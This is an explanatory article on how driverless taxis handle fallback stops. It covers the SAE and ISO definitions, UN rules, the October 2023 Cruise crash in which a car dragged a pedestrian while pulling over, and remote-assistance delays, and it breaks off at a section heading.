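# Robotaxi stalls and pull-over maneuvers that harmed or obstructed others

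## What a driverless car does when it cannot continue

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver on board. In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran robotaxis in ordinary traffic in San Francisco. Most robotaxi trips reach the passenger's destination, but some do not because a sensor fails, a crash blocks the road, or the software cannot classify what is in front of the car. What the car does in these cases is called its fallback.

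A robotaxi has no driver to pull over and inspect a problem, so engineers have to write its fallback in advance, for situations they can only partly foresee. Sometimes the fallback has caused harm. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the street while pulling over. At other times, robotaxis have stopped in groups in the middle of traffic or in the way of fire crews.

### The vocabulary of SAE J3016

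Most of the field's terms come from J3016, a document in which SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The same text, with small editorial differences, appears as ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It defines the "dynamic driving task" as the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can do all of this work on a sustained basis.

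At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives with help from the system. From Level 3 up, the automated driving system does the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only in the conditions it was designed for. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) calls those conditions the operational design domain. For a robotaxi, they might be streets within a boundary set on a map, up to a certain speed, by day or night, but not in snow. It also specifies that a level describes the role the designers intended for the system, not its actual performance.

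Under J3016, a fallback is needed when a failure affects the driving or the car leaves its operational design domain. The response depends on the level of automation. A Level 3 system can hand the driving to a person, known in J3016 as the fallback-ready user. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. At 25 mph, a common city speed limit, a car travels about 180 feet in five seconds.

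A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over. The passenger in a robotaxi may be asleep, and between fares there is no passenger. J3016 therefore requires a Level 4 system to perform the fallback itself. A car that can pull onto the shoulder when it is clear, but otherwise needs a human, is still Level 3. Designers of a Level 4 car may prevent people from intervening in the fallback if they think human intervention would raise the risk of a crash.

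The fallback aims to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The movement that gets the car there is the minimal-risk maneuver. In J3016's example, a Level 4 car in a city center has a failure, turns on its hazard flashers, steers to the shoulder, parks and automatically summons help.

The automated driving system cannot do any of this if the failure has disabled it. A separate vehicle function then brings the car to a controlled stop along its existing path. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from fallback.

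### The options and what each one risks

The car in the worked example has a shoulder and can still steer, but other cars may lack one or both. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, set out to match the car's behavior to its surroundings and condition. The choices range roughly from the least drastic to the most passive, and each trades one risk for another.

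The car can keep driving in what J3016 calls a "limp-home mode", with limits on its speed or steering. A fault that leaves the brakes and most of the sensors working might trigger this mode. The car avoids becoming an obstacle, but it continues to drive among pedestrians and cyclists with a fault. J3016 also allows a car to leave its operational design domain temporarily during a fallback. That makes sense if the only good place to stop is just outside the domain, but it puts the car somewhere it was not designed to drive.

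Stopping in the lane suits a car that has lost the sensing it needs to go anywhere else. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), covers two versions. In a straight stop, the car brakes along its current line, and in an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay within its lane. *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. An immediate halt might be right for that shuttle because it minimizes the distance driven with bad information. But the shuttle then sits in a live lane, where another driver may hit it from behind and buses and ambulances have to find a way around it.

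For a car on a highway with only a minor sensor fault, BSI suggests steering to the hard shoulder, slowing gently and switching on the hazard lights. This kind of pull-over makes sense on a highway, but city streets seldom have shoulders. To reach the curb, the car may have to cross another lane or a bicycle lane, and there are often people in between. Pulling over clears the blocked lane, but it requires more driving after something has already gone wrong. Its safety depends on how accurately the system detects what is beside, ahead of and underneath the car.

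If the fault allows more time, the car can drive out of the area. Draft guidance for the newest UN rules, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, includes exiting the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot among the possible ways to end the maneuver. A robotaxi could also turn into a side street or head for its depot. Driving farther gives the car a better place to stop but keeps a faulty vehicle in traffic longer.

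Last, the car can stop where it is and wait for remote assistance. Staff elsewhere see its video and advise it, usually without steering. Waymo told Congress that its remote staff do not directly control, steer or drive the vehicle, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). A car may ask for help even when nothing is broken. Waymo's software can treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation first, according to a company statement reproduced in law professor Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A person may well judge an odd scene better than the software does, but the car stands in the road while it waits. How long it waits depends on whether the network is working and how many other cars are waiting for an answer. If advice does not help, the company has to send someone to drive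 or tow the car away, which is called retrieval.

A real fallback can involve several of these in sequence. A car might slow down, stop, wait for advice and then pull over, with a different risk at each step.

Under ISO 23793-1, a minimal-risk maneuver is a last resort. Once it starts, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. A temporary stop inside the operational design domain does not count as a minimal-risk maneuver. So a robotaxi that stops in a junction for ten minutes to wait for a remote adviser, holding up the traffic behind it, may count as operating normally the whole time under the standard.

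Emergency braking also falls outside the term, because ISO treats collision avoidance as a separate function that runs in parallel with the maneuver. The maneuver should stop the car in the safest achievable way, even if a quicker stop is possible, and it may break traffic rules to do so. ISO gives stopping in a travel lane as an example of a permissible violation.

### What the definition leaves open

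A car in a "minimal risk condition" is not guaranteed to be safe. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016, the taxonomy that defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. J3016 gives engineers and lawyers a common way to say who or what performs the fallback, and a car can meet its definition while stopped somewhere dangerous.

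The wording is also narrow. The stated purpose of the stop is to reduce the risk of a crash. That does not cover blocking a fire engine or stranding a passenger in the middle of a junction.

It is not entirely clear whether a stop in an active travel lane qualifies. Smith considers three cases in an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022). In the first, a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. In the second, a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. In both cases, stopping in the lane is the best that any driver could do. In the third, a deer destroys the car's critical sensors. The car can still move and the shoulder is still there, but the system can no longer detect whether the way to it is clear, so it stops in the lane.

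J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the failure, so all three stops can qualify. Smith argues that this makes Level 4 circular. If the condition is whatever state the system can still reach after the failure, every system that reliably stops will always reach it. A system that can only stop in its lane would then be Level 4. But the standard example of a Level 3 feature also stops the car when the human fails to respond, without consistently getting it to the shoulder, so the definition would no longer separate the two levels.

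The logic seems right, and it matters in practice because a company that calls its car Level 4 is telling the public that no human needs to rescue it. Smith has proposed adding a minimum requirement to the definition. He concedes that this would require distinguishing the automated driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which is difficult because nobody can say with much confidence which of the two a brake actuator belongs to. He has also asked whether a car that pauses in a live lane for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, is better described as Level 3. His answer is conditional because he does not know exactly what Waymo's system does while it waits.

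J3016 has not changed on this point. SAE's catalog dates the latest revision to 30 April 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), that revision was meant to clarify the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, and it added terms for remote support. A successor to the standard's ISO counterpart has been in development since August 2023, and DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project listing from the German standards body, puts it at the committee-draft stage. Smith expects the new text may say "mitigated risk condition" instead, which would be a weaker claim. California's vehicle code defines an autonomous vehicle by reference to the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a new edition would not change the state's definition unless the legislature acted.

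### What the international rules ask of the maneuver

J3016 only supplies words. Three other texts set requirements, and none of them was written with a San Francisco robotaxi chiefly in mind.

ISO 23793-1, published in July 2024, comes closest to describing the mechanics. It sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, including how the car decelerates, how well it holds its lane and how it stays stopped afterward. This first part of the standard lists the road-shoulder stop as a type but sets no detailed requirements for it. It also doesn't cover how a system should detect a failure, or whether and when it should start the maneuver. ISO says this is because the possible causes are numerous and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them.

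UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is older and is binding in the countries that apply it. The first version was for highways at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, provisions on minimal-risk maneuvers and a response to emergency vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations counts 57 parties to it. The United States is not one of them because it never joined the underlying 1958 agreement, and the regulation does not cover city taxis. It requires the vehicle to come to a standstill after a detectable collision, but the sentence quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* does not specify how long the vehicle must remain stopped.

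In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved global rules for automated driving systems, which cover driverless cars in general. The rules require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, audited safety management, and continuous monitoring after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must make a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The drafters chose to rely on safety cases more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

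The same preference applies to fallback. These rules, which already use the term "mitigated risk condition", set out when a car must reach one but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The draft guidance adds only that the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. Stopping in the lane and stopping on the shoulder both appear as examples. In an April 2026 comment that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes, SAE observed that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition, but need not report reaching it in an unsafe place or any conflicts with other road users along the way.

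The safety-case approach is defensible because drafters in Geneva cannot write rules for every street. But it leaves the hard judgment to the manufacturer, who argues that the vehicle is safe, and to whoever audits that argument.

These rules are not yet binding as a UN regulation. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), they will count as adopted, as Regulation 185, after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. That would be the end of January 2027.

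### Cruise, Waymo and the agencies that oversee them

In California in 2023, no detailed rule specified where a stopped Cruise or Waymo robotaxi should be. The companies operated under permits from two state agencies with different responsibilities.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the safety of driverless cars and issues separate permits for testing and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers for money and issues its own permits for robotaxi service. A company needs its DMV permit before it can get one from the CPUC. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can investigate defects and order recalls but does not license taxi services.

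This list does not include the city, which issues none of the permits. But San Francisco's fire department and transport agency deal with a stalled car before state or federal officials hear of it. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field.

By the summer of 2023, numerous incidents had damaged Cruise's relations with the city, especially over congestion and interference with emergency crews, according to Koopman. Cruise had permission from the DMV to operate without a safety driver and from the CPUC to charge for rides. In August, after contentious hearings, the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

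Contractors in Arizona, 700 or 800 miles away by Koopman's estimate, provided remote assistance for Cruise's cars. Other contractors in San Francisco went out to recover disabled cars. Nobody watched any one car continuously, so the software operated without human help in the first seconds of a fallback.

### Harm from moving, harm from standing still, and plain bad driving

Complaints about robotaxis tend to group together problems that have different causes. A letter from the union SEIU California, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, lists cars that blocked ambulances alongside cars that illegally passed school buses and drove over fire hoses. A better fallback would prevent only some of these problems.

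Harm from moving happens when a car that should have stayed put drives on or pulls over and hurts someone. Harm from standing still happens when a stationary car blocks a lane, a junction, a bus or an ambulance, or when another driver runs into it. Passing a stopped school bus is an ordinary driving error, made during a normal trip with no fallback under way, so it belongs to neither category.

The October 2023 crash involved two of these within a few seconds. Before the impact, the Cruise car sped up while a pedestrian was in the crosswalk ahead, and it braked later than it could have. Koopman treats both as failures of ordinary driving. The pull-over that followed was a case of harm from moving. A perfect pull-over would not have kept the car from hitting her, and better braking alone would have left the same pull-over logic in place for the next collision.

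Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a car mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a child, brakes, and then waits in the lane for remote assistance, blocking an ambulance. The car braked because of an ordinary perception error, but the ambulance is delayed because the car is standing still. It makes sense to classify such cases by what the car was doing when the harm occurred. By that test, harm caused during a wait for remote assistance counts as harm from standing still, even where ISO would not call the wait a minimal-risk maneuver.

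## Deciding whether to move after a collision: the pedestrian dragged on 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside ran over a woman in downtown San Francisco, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Its software was pulling the car over to clear the lane after a crash, and nothing on the car had broken.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the CPUC after blacking out much of Exponent's account of how the software works. Koopman, who merged the two reports' timelines into one, recommends assuming that both reports put the company in the best possible light. That seems sensible, since Cruise paid for them and supplied the data Exponent used. For the same reason,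 the reports' concessions deserve more weight than their defenses of the company.

### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise had named Panini, was waiting at a red light on the north side of Market Street, in the right-hand of two lanes. A human-driven Nissan Sentra was waiting in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars started across the intersection. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and into the Nissan's, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

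The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. It carried her on its hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds while the driver swerved left and back to the right. She fell off the right side and landed face down in the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent timed these events from the moment the robotaxi touched the woman, so negative numbers in the table are seconds before contact. The entry for remote assistance comes from Koopman's merged timeline.

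| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it is doing about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
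| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control cuts in because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a fault state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The woman ended up under the rear of the car, with its left rear tire on her legs. A bystander called 911. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and used the car's voice link to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her, according to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

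Two cars had already hit the pedestrian, so it is hard to say how much of her injury came from the dragging. The DMV wrote cautiously in its suspension order that the pull-over "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse. The physical evidence supports his view. A Cruise contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path and reported pieces of skin two to three car lengths behind it.

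### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's software included a collision detection subsystem, which was responsible for detecting collisions and choosing how the car should respond. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others stop and stay where it was, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how serious the collision seemed.

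Redactions in Exponent's report hide the exact thresholds, but the visible text shows how the subsystem worked in outline. The subsystem first checked whether the other party was a motor vehicle or other large object. It classified everything else as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It then estimated whether the contact was at the front, rear, left or right, and ranked the severity by how likely an injury was. For this collision, a frontal impact should have produced an emergency stop. A side impact ranked as less severe and led to a pull-over, which Cruise called an "outermost lane stop".

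Exponent's public text gives no reason for treating frontal and side collisions so differently, beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. A plausible reason is that someone hit by the front of a car may well be lying in front of it or underneath it, while someone clipped by its side usually ends up beside it. But that reasoning only works if the software can tell which part of the car made contact.

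On 2 October the subsystem misidentified where the car had hit the pedestrian. It located impacts using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was lying low and close to the bumper, where the lidar sensors could detect little more than one raised leg, bent up and out toward the Nissan's lane. The tracking data therefore placed her at the side of the car, and the subsystem recorded a side impact.

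Another part of the software had got this roughly right, detecting "occupied space" directly in front of the car and braking for it. Exponent does not explain why the software still got the location of the impact wrong despite that detection.

After the Nissan hit the woman, the software stopped reliably classifying her as a pedestrian. Exponent also found that this did not affect what the car did next, because the software treated unclassified objects the same way as pedestrians. Under Cruise's rules, the car was already responding to a possible collision with a person. But it had the wrong location for that person, and the rules allowed it to drive on after hitting someone with its side.

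A second error kept the car from staying where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane behind flexible posts between it and the curb, so it met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. But Cruise's digital map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed there despite misjudging the impact. Pulling over added risk with almost no benefit to traffic, since the car was already in the lane it was trying to reach.

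The car stood still for 0.05 seconds. Even that might have satisfied the UN lane-keeping rule on stopping after a collision, quoted earlier, because the rule sets no minimum duration.

The next morning, while preparing for a meeting with NHTSA, Cruise staff gave a different explanation for the pull-over. According to their notes, remote staff had labeled the crash a "minor collision", which the car was designed to respond to by pulling over. This can't be right, because the car was moving again before the remote staff in Arizona could have watched a video of the crash.

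### The fault that ended the dragging

More signs that something was wrong were available once the car was moving. The anti-lock brakes had activated as the front wheel went over the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera from the impact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Traction control then activated, and Koopman reads the wheel-speed plots as showing the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph while the car moved much more slowly.

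None of this led the software to recognize a person under the car. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, which the software misclassified as a mechanical fault.

Cruise graded such faults on a five-step scale. At the first two steps the car kept driving, and at the third it pulled over. At the fourth it slowed gradually while avoiding places like junctions, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. Exponent describes the stop on 2 October as immediate, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. That supports Koopman's view that the stop better fits the gradual slowing of the fourth step.

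The car could have dragged the pedestrian farther. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, and that the cars' programming let them travel as far as 100 feet, or a full block, to find a safe place to stop. The 100-foot figure comes from Quinn Emanuel's account of a meeting, not from the engineering analysis, so it is best read as an upper limit on the search. The car stopped after 20 feet because of a wheel-slip fault that had nothing to do with detecting people.

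### What a few seconds of waiting would have changed

The car sent a request for help to the remote assistance center in Arizona and then, as Koopman points out, moved off without waiting for an answer. Within seconds it also sent a three-second clip of the collision. The car had begun to pull over by the time the clip reached the staff's screens, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024). One operator later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

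Remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, or roughly three seconds after the car first stopped. This was about normal for Cruise. A company spokesperson told CNBC that staff answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds, in an exchange reproduced in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. If the car had stayed stopped for about three seconds, remote staff would have been connected before it moved again.

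If that person had then needed another 12 seconds to work out what had happened, the total wait would have been 15 seconds, slightly less than the 17 or so the car had just spent at the red light. With traffic arriving at one car every two seconds, about as much as a single lane can carry, seven or eight drivers would have had to wait. In this case the wait would have added almost no delay, because an injured woman was lying in the road and the lane was going to close anyway.

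Holding the car in place after a collision only works if it stays there until someone has checked that it can move safely. A timer alone would not have helped, because if the car had waited five seconds and then pulled over by default, it would still have dragged the pedestrian.

The remote staff would probably have made the right decision, although the evidence is limited. According to an interviewer's notes, one operator had seen the woman "flung onto hood of AV" and said you could see and hear the bumps. This conflicts with Exponent's finding, from the video, that she landed on the road. The operator may have been remembering the Nissan's hood, but anyone who had seen either would have known that a car had hit a person. Another control room worker told Mathews about leaving the room for a while after watching a longer clip, "because it was hard to watch". It seems unlikely that someone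 in that state would have told the car to carry on. The live view from the left-side camera would also have shown the woman's legs.

Cruise's incident team classed the crash as minor, apparently based on what remote staff had reported, and took two hours to upgrade it. It is still unclear exactly what the operators saw. Quinn Emanuel learned about the two key witnesses only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. Koopman writes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, but the notes establish only that one operator saw the car pulling over, not that anyone realized a woman was underneath.

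Holding still after every contact would also have drawbacks. Former employees told Mathews about people throwing rocks at the windshields, and about a man who repeatedly chased the cars with a hatchet, sometimes while passengers were inside. Those passengers would want the car to drive away, whatever had just hit it. This is a reason to answer quickly and to distinguish an attack from a collision with a person, but it does little to justify driving off within 0.05 seconds of running someone over.

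Koopman concludes that safety justifies a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, regardless of public pressure to keep the roads clear. In his companion paper he goes further, arguing that given how immature the technology was, software should not move a car after an injury crash unless a human driver is involved or a remote operator responds very fast.

### Whether the car could have avoided hitting her

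Cruise has consistently said that its robotaxi could not have avoided hitting the woman. In the blog post announcing the two reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". If that is true, the company is responsible only for the pull-over that night.

Exponent was more careful, writing that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Its case rests partly on human reaction times. A driver typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop from the robotaxi's speed would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and she landed in the robotaxi's lane only 0.78 seconds before it hit her. So a reasonable human driver who first reacted to the Nissan's impact would probably have hit her too.

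Software can react faster than that, however. Exponent also calculated that, allowing for the lag in the brakes, the robotaxi could have missed her if it had begun braking no later than 0.78 seconds before contact, exactly when she landed. The car issued its braking command about half a second after that and had slowed by only 0.5 mph by impact. Exponent accepts that braking at any point in that half second might have made the collision less severe.

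Exponent also writes that the collision might have been unavoidable "even if" the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. It is hard to see why, since a reaction at that point would have come about two seconds before the deadline. Exponent may have had in mind a realistic response, such as easing off, rather than an emergency stop, but it does not specify this in the public version of the report.

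Koopman's case starts earlier, when the woman was in the robotaxi's lane and the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, and Koopman reads this as applying whatever the traffic signal shows. Then, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, her predicted path and the Nissan's became consistent with a collision. The software compared each path with the robotaxi's own but never checked whether the Nissan and the woman might hit each other. After they collided, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated.

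The prediction that the woman would clear the robotaxi's lane was correct, and the robotaxi would not have endangered her if the Nissan had stopped. But by accelerating, the robotaxi used up the margin for something going wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that at 10 mph the car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian, even with its actual half-second reaction time. At 18.4 mph, it could just have stopped in the 21.5 feet available if it had begun braking at once. Stopping distance shrinks at least in proportion to speed, so at 10 mph it would have needed no more than 12 feet, plus about another 8 for the delay. This assumes that she landed the same distance ahead, although a slower car would have been farther back and had more room.

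So "unavoidable" is too strong, since it holds only for a human driver who is already doing 18 mph and has noticed nothing unusual. A driver who had slowed for the woman in the crosswalk might well have avoided hitting her, and Exponent concedes that some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing the Nissan hit her. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, first treating the robotaxi as skilled enough to accelerate toward a pedestrian because it can predict where she will go, then requiring only that it do no worse than an ordinary human.

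Cruise staff thought the sequence too far-fetched to design for, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Vogt labeled it an "edge case". Koopman replies that a car knocking a pedestrian into the next lane is quite foreseeable. Software can slow down when a car is about to hit someone a few feet away without predicting the exact path of the tumbling body, which may be impossible.

### A misread impact or a bad rule

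There is less disagreement about the pull-over itself. Exponent named the false detection of a side impact as the root cause and the mislabeled map as a contributing factor. Cruise accepted this and said it matched its own analysis. On this account, the rule for choosing between stopping and pulling over was sound, but the software applied it to incorrect information.

Koopman objects to the rule. The car had hit something that its software could not identify and presumed might be a person, and he thinks moving again without a human check is a poor approach to safety, however well the sensors work. Maps will always contain errors, so a design that drags someone when the map is wrong is not robust enough. He wants the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath the car, to be unambiguous before it moves.

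Both accounts fit the facts, but Koopman's explains more. Better impact detection or a better map would have prevented this dragging, but neither would help the next time a person is lying outside the lidar's view, which is a predictable place for someone to be after a car has hit them. Exponent looked for failed hardware and faulty software and found neither. The system worked more or less as Cruise had designed it, so the design is the natural place to look for the cause.

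Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Reuters, in a story carried by Carrier Management (2024), took this to mean that a human would have done better. Not knowing where on the car the impact was, or whether it involved a person, would be such a driver's reason to get out and look.

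Koopman suggests that Cruise may have built its car to be so quick to clear the road because the company had been criticized for earlier, well-publicized stalls that blocked travel lanes. The public reports contain no direct evidence for this.

In the recall documents, Cruise told NHTSA that the system's purpose after a collision was to minimize "safety risks and other disruption", so keeping traffic moving was one of the aims. But the affected software went back to 26 October 2021, about a month after Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco and well before the arguments of summer 2023. The criticism can hardly have created the pull-over response, unless Cruise changed the settings later. It may have made the company less willing to reconsider that response.

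### What the recall changed

On 3 October, the day after the collision, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people very close by or underneath. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify grounding it, given its overall safety record. The cars kept carrying passengers until the DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had failed to tell it about the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later.

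In early November, Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in all 950 units of its driverless software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that, after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path, the car could pull over when it should have remained stationary. In acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted more generally that additional movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

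The remedy was a software update to the same subsystem. Cruise stated that an updated car would have stayed still on 2 October, but did not explain how. The update may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, which would leave the old rule in place. Or it may have made the car stay still after any collision that could involve a person, which would largely meet Koopman's objection. The recall documents are compatible with both. They do not mention the mislabeled map, a wait for remote staff, or the late braking before the impact.

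After about three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise also estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles. If the true rate had been one in 10 million, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance would have been about 39%. At one in 100 million, it would have been about 5%. A single crash cannot establish the rate, but it makes the optimistic end of the range look doubtful. Even that rate would not be negligible, since it covers only one defect and, as Koopman notes, traffic deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles.

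NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, and closed it in January 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), investigators analyzed 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five a collision, three of them causing injuries. The agency found that the car took avoiding action each time but did not avoid the collision. That finding doesn't settle the argument over the first impact, because braking a quarter of a second before hitting someone also counts as avoiding action.

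The agency closed the case because the recall addressed the cars' behavior after a collision and because Cruise had gone out of business, with none of its software left on public roads. Cruise had installed the update on its supervised test cars in 2023, but it seems never to have been properly tested in driverless service.

The underlying problem also turned up at another company, Zoox. On 8 May 2025, someone on an electric scooter ran into an empty, stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The car then began to move but did not touch the rider, whose injuries from the initial collision were minor. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), this happened because a car that was stopped or moving at less than about 1 mph could lose track of a person lying next to it and set off.

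Zoox paused its driverless cars the same day, updated the software, and recalled all 270 vehicles that had been running the earlier version. Its cars also had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, which the company cited as a reason the risk did not arise at higher speeds. Zoox did not say in the recall report whether that system raised an alert on 8 May, but if it did, the alert did not keep the car from moving.

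## Stopping when remote help is slow or out of reach: group stalls in 2022, 2023 and 2025

Holding a car still after a collision only makes sense if someone can check the scene soon. Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds on the night of the dragging. On other days, remote staff lost contact with the cars or had too many to handle, and robotaxis stood in traffic for ten minutes or more, often in groups.

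These stalls caused far less bodily harm than the dragging. But anyone designing a fallback that has the car stop and wait for a human needs to know how long the wait can get when many cars need help at once.

### How a car gets remote help

Waymo described its process in *Fleet response* (2024) and again in a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office published the replies in one file, which begins with the reply from Aurora, a driverless-truck company: Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

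When the driving software encounters something ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an odd pattern, it sends a request for advice, sometimes even when it could confidently continue without help. The request goes to an available assistant in a shared pool, who must have passed a test for that kind of question. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

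The exchange is mostly questions and answers. The software might send a question such as which lane the cones are closing. In harder cases, the assistant can suggest a lane or path for the car. The software checks the suggestion against current sensor data and can reject it. The assistant then returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

According to Waymo's letter, the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds". The software keeps making its own decisions while it waits and usually resolves the problem itself before the assistant answers, so a request doesn't always mean the car has stopped. A stopped car may start moving again on its own, or Waymo may have to send a roadside crew. If the connection fails completely, Waymo's cars are supposed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

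Other companies handle this differently, according to their letters to Markey. When a Motional car meets something unfamiliar, it typically makes a controlled stop and then requests remote help. Tesla, which has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, lets its staff drive the car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Tesla argues that this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to arrive. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

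A small staff can look after a large fleet because cars normally need help at different times and for different reasons. That stops being true when the cars share a problem. One failed server can cut off dozens of cars, and a blackout can give a whole fleet the same problem within minutes. On a narrow street, one stopped car can trap several others, each of which then needs help with a blocked lane.

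### Cruise loses contact with its cars in 2022

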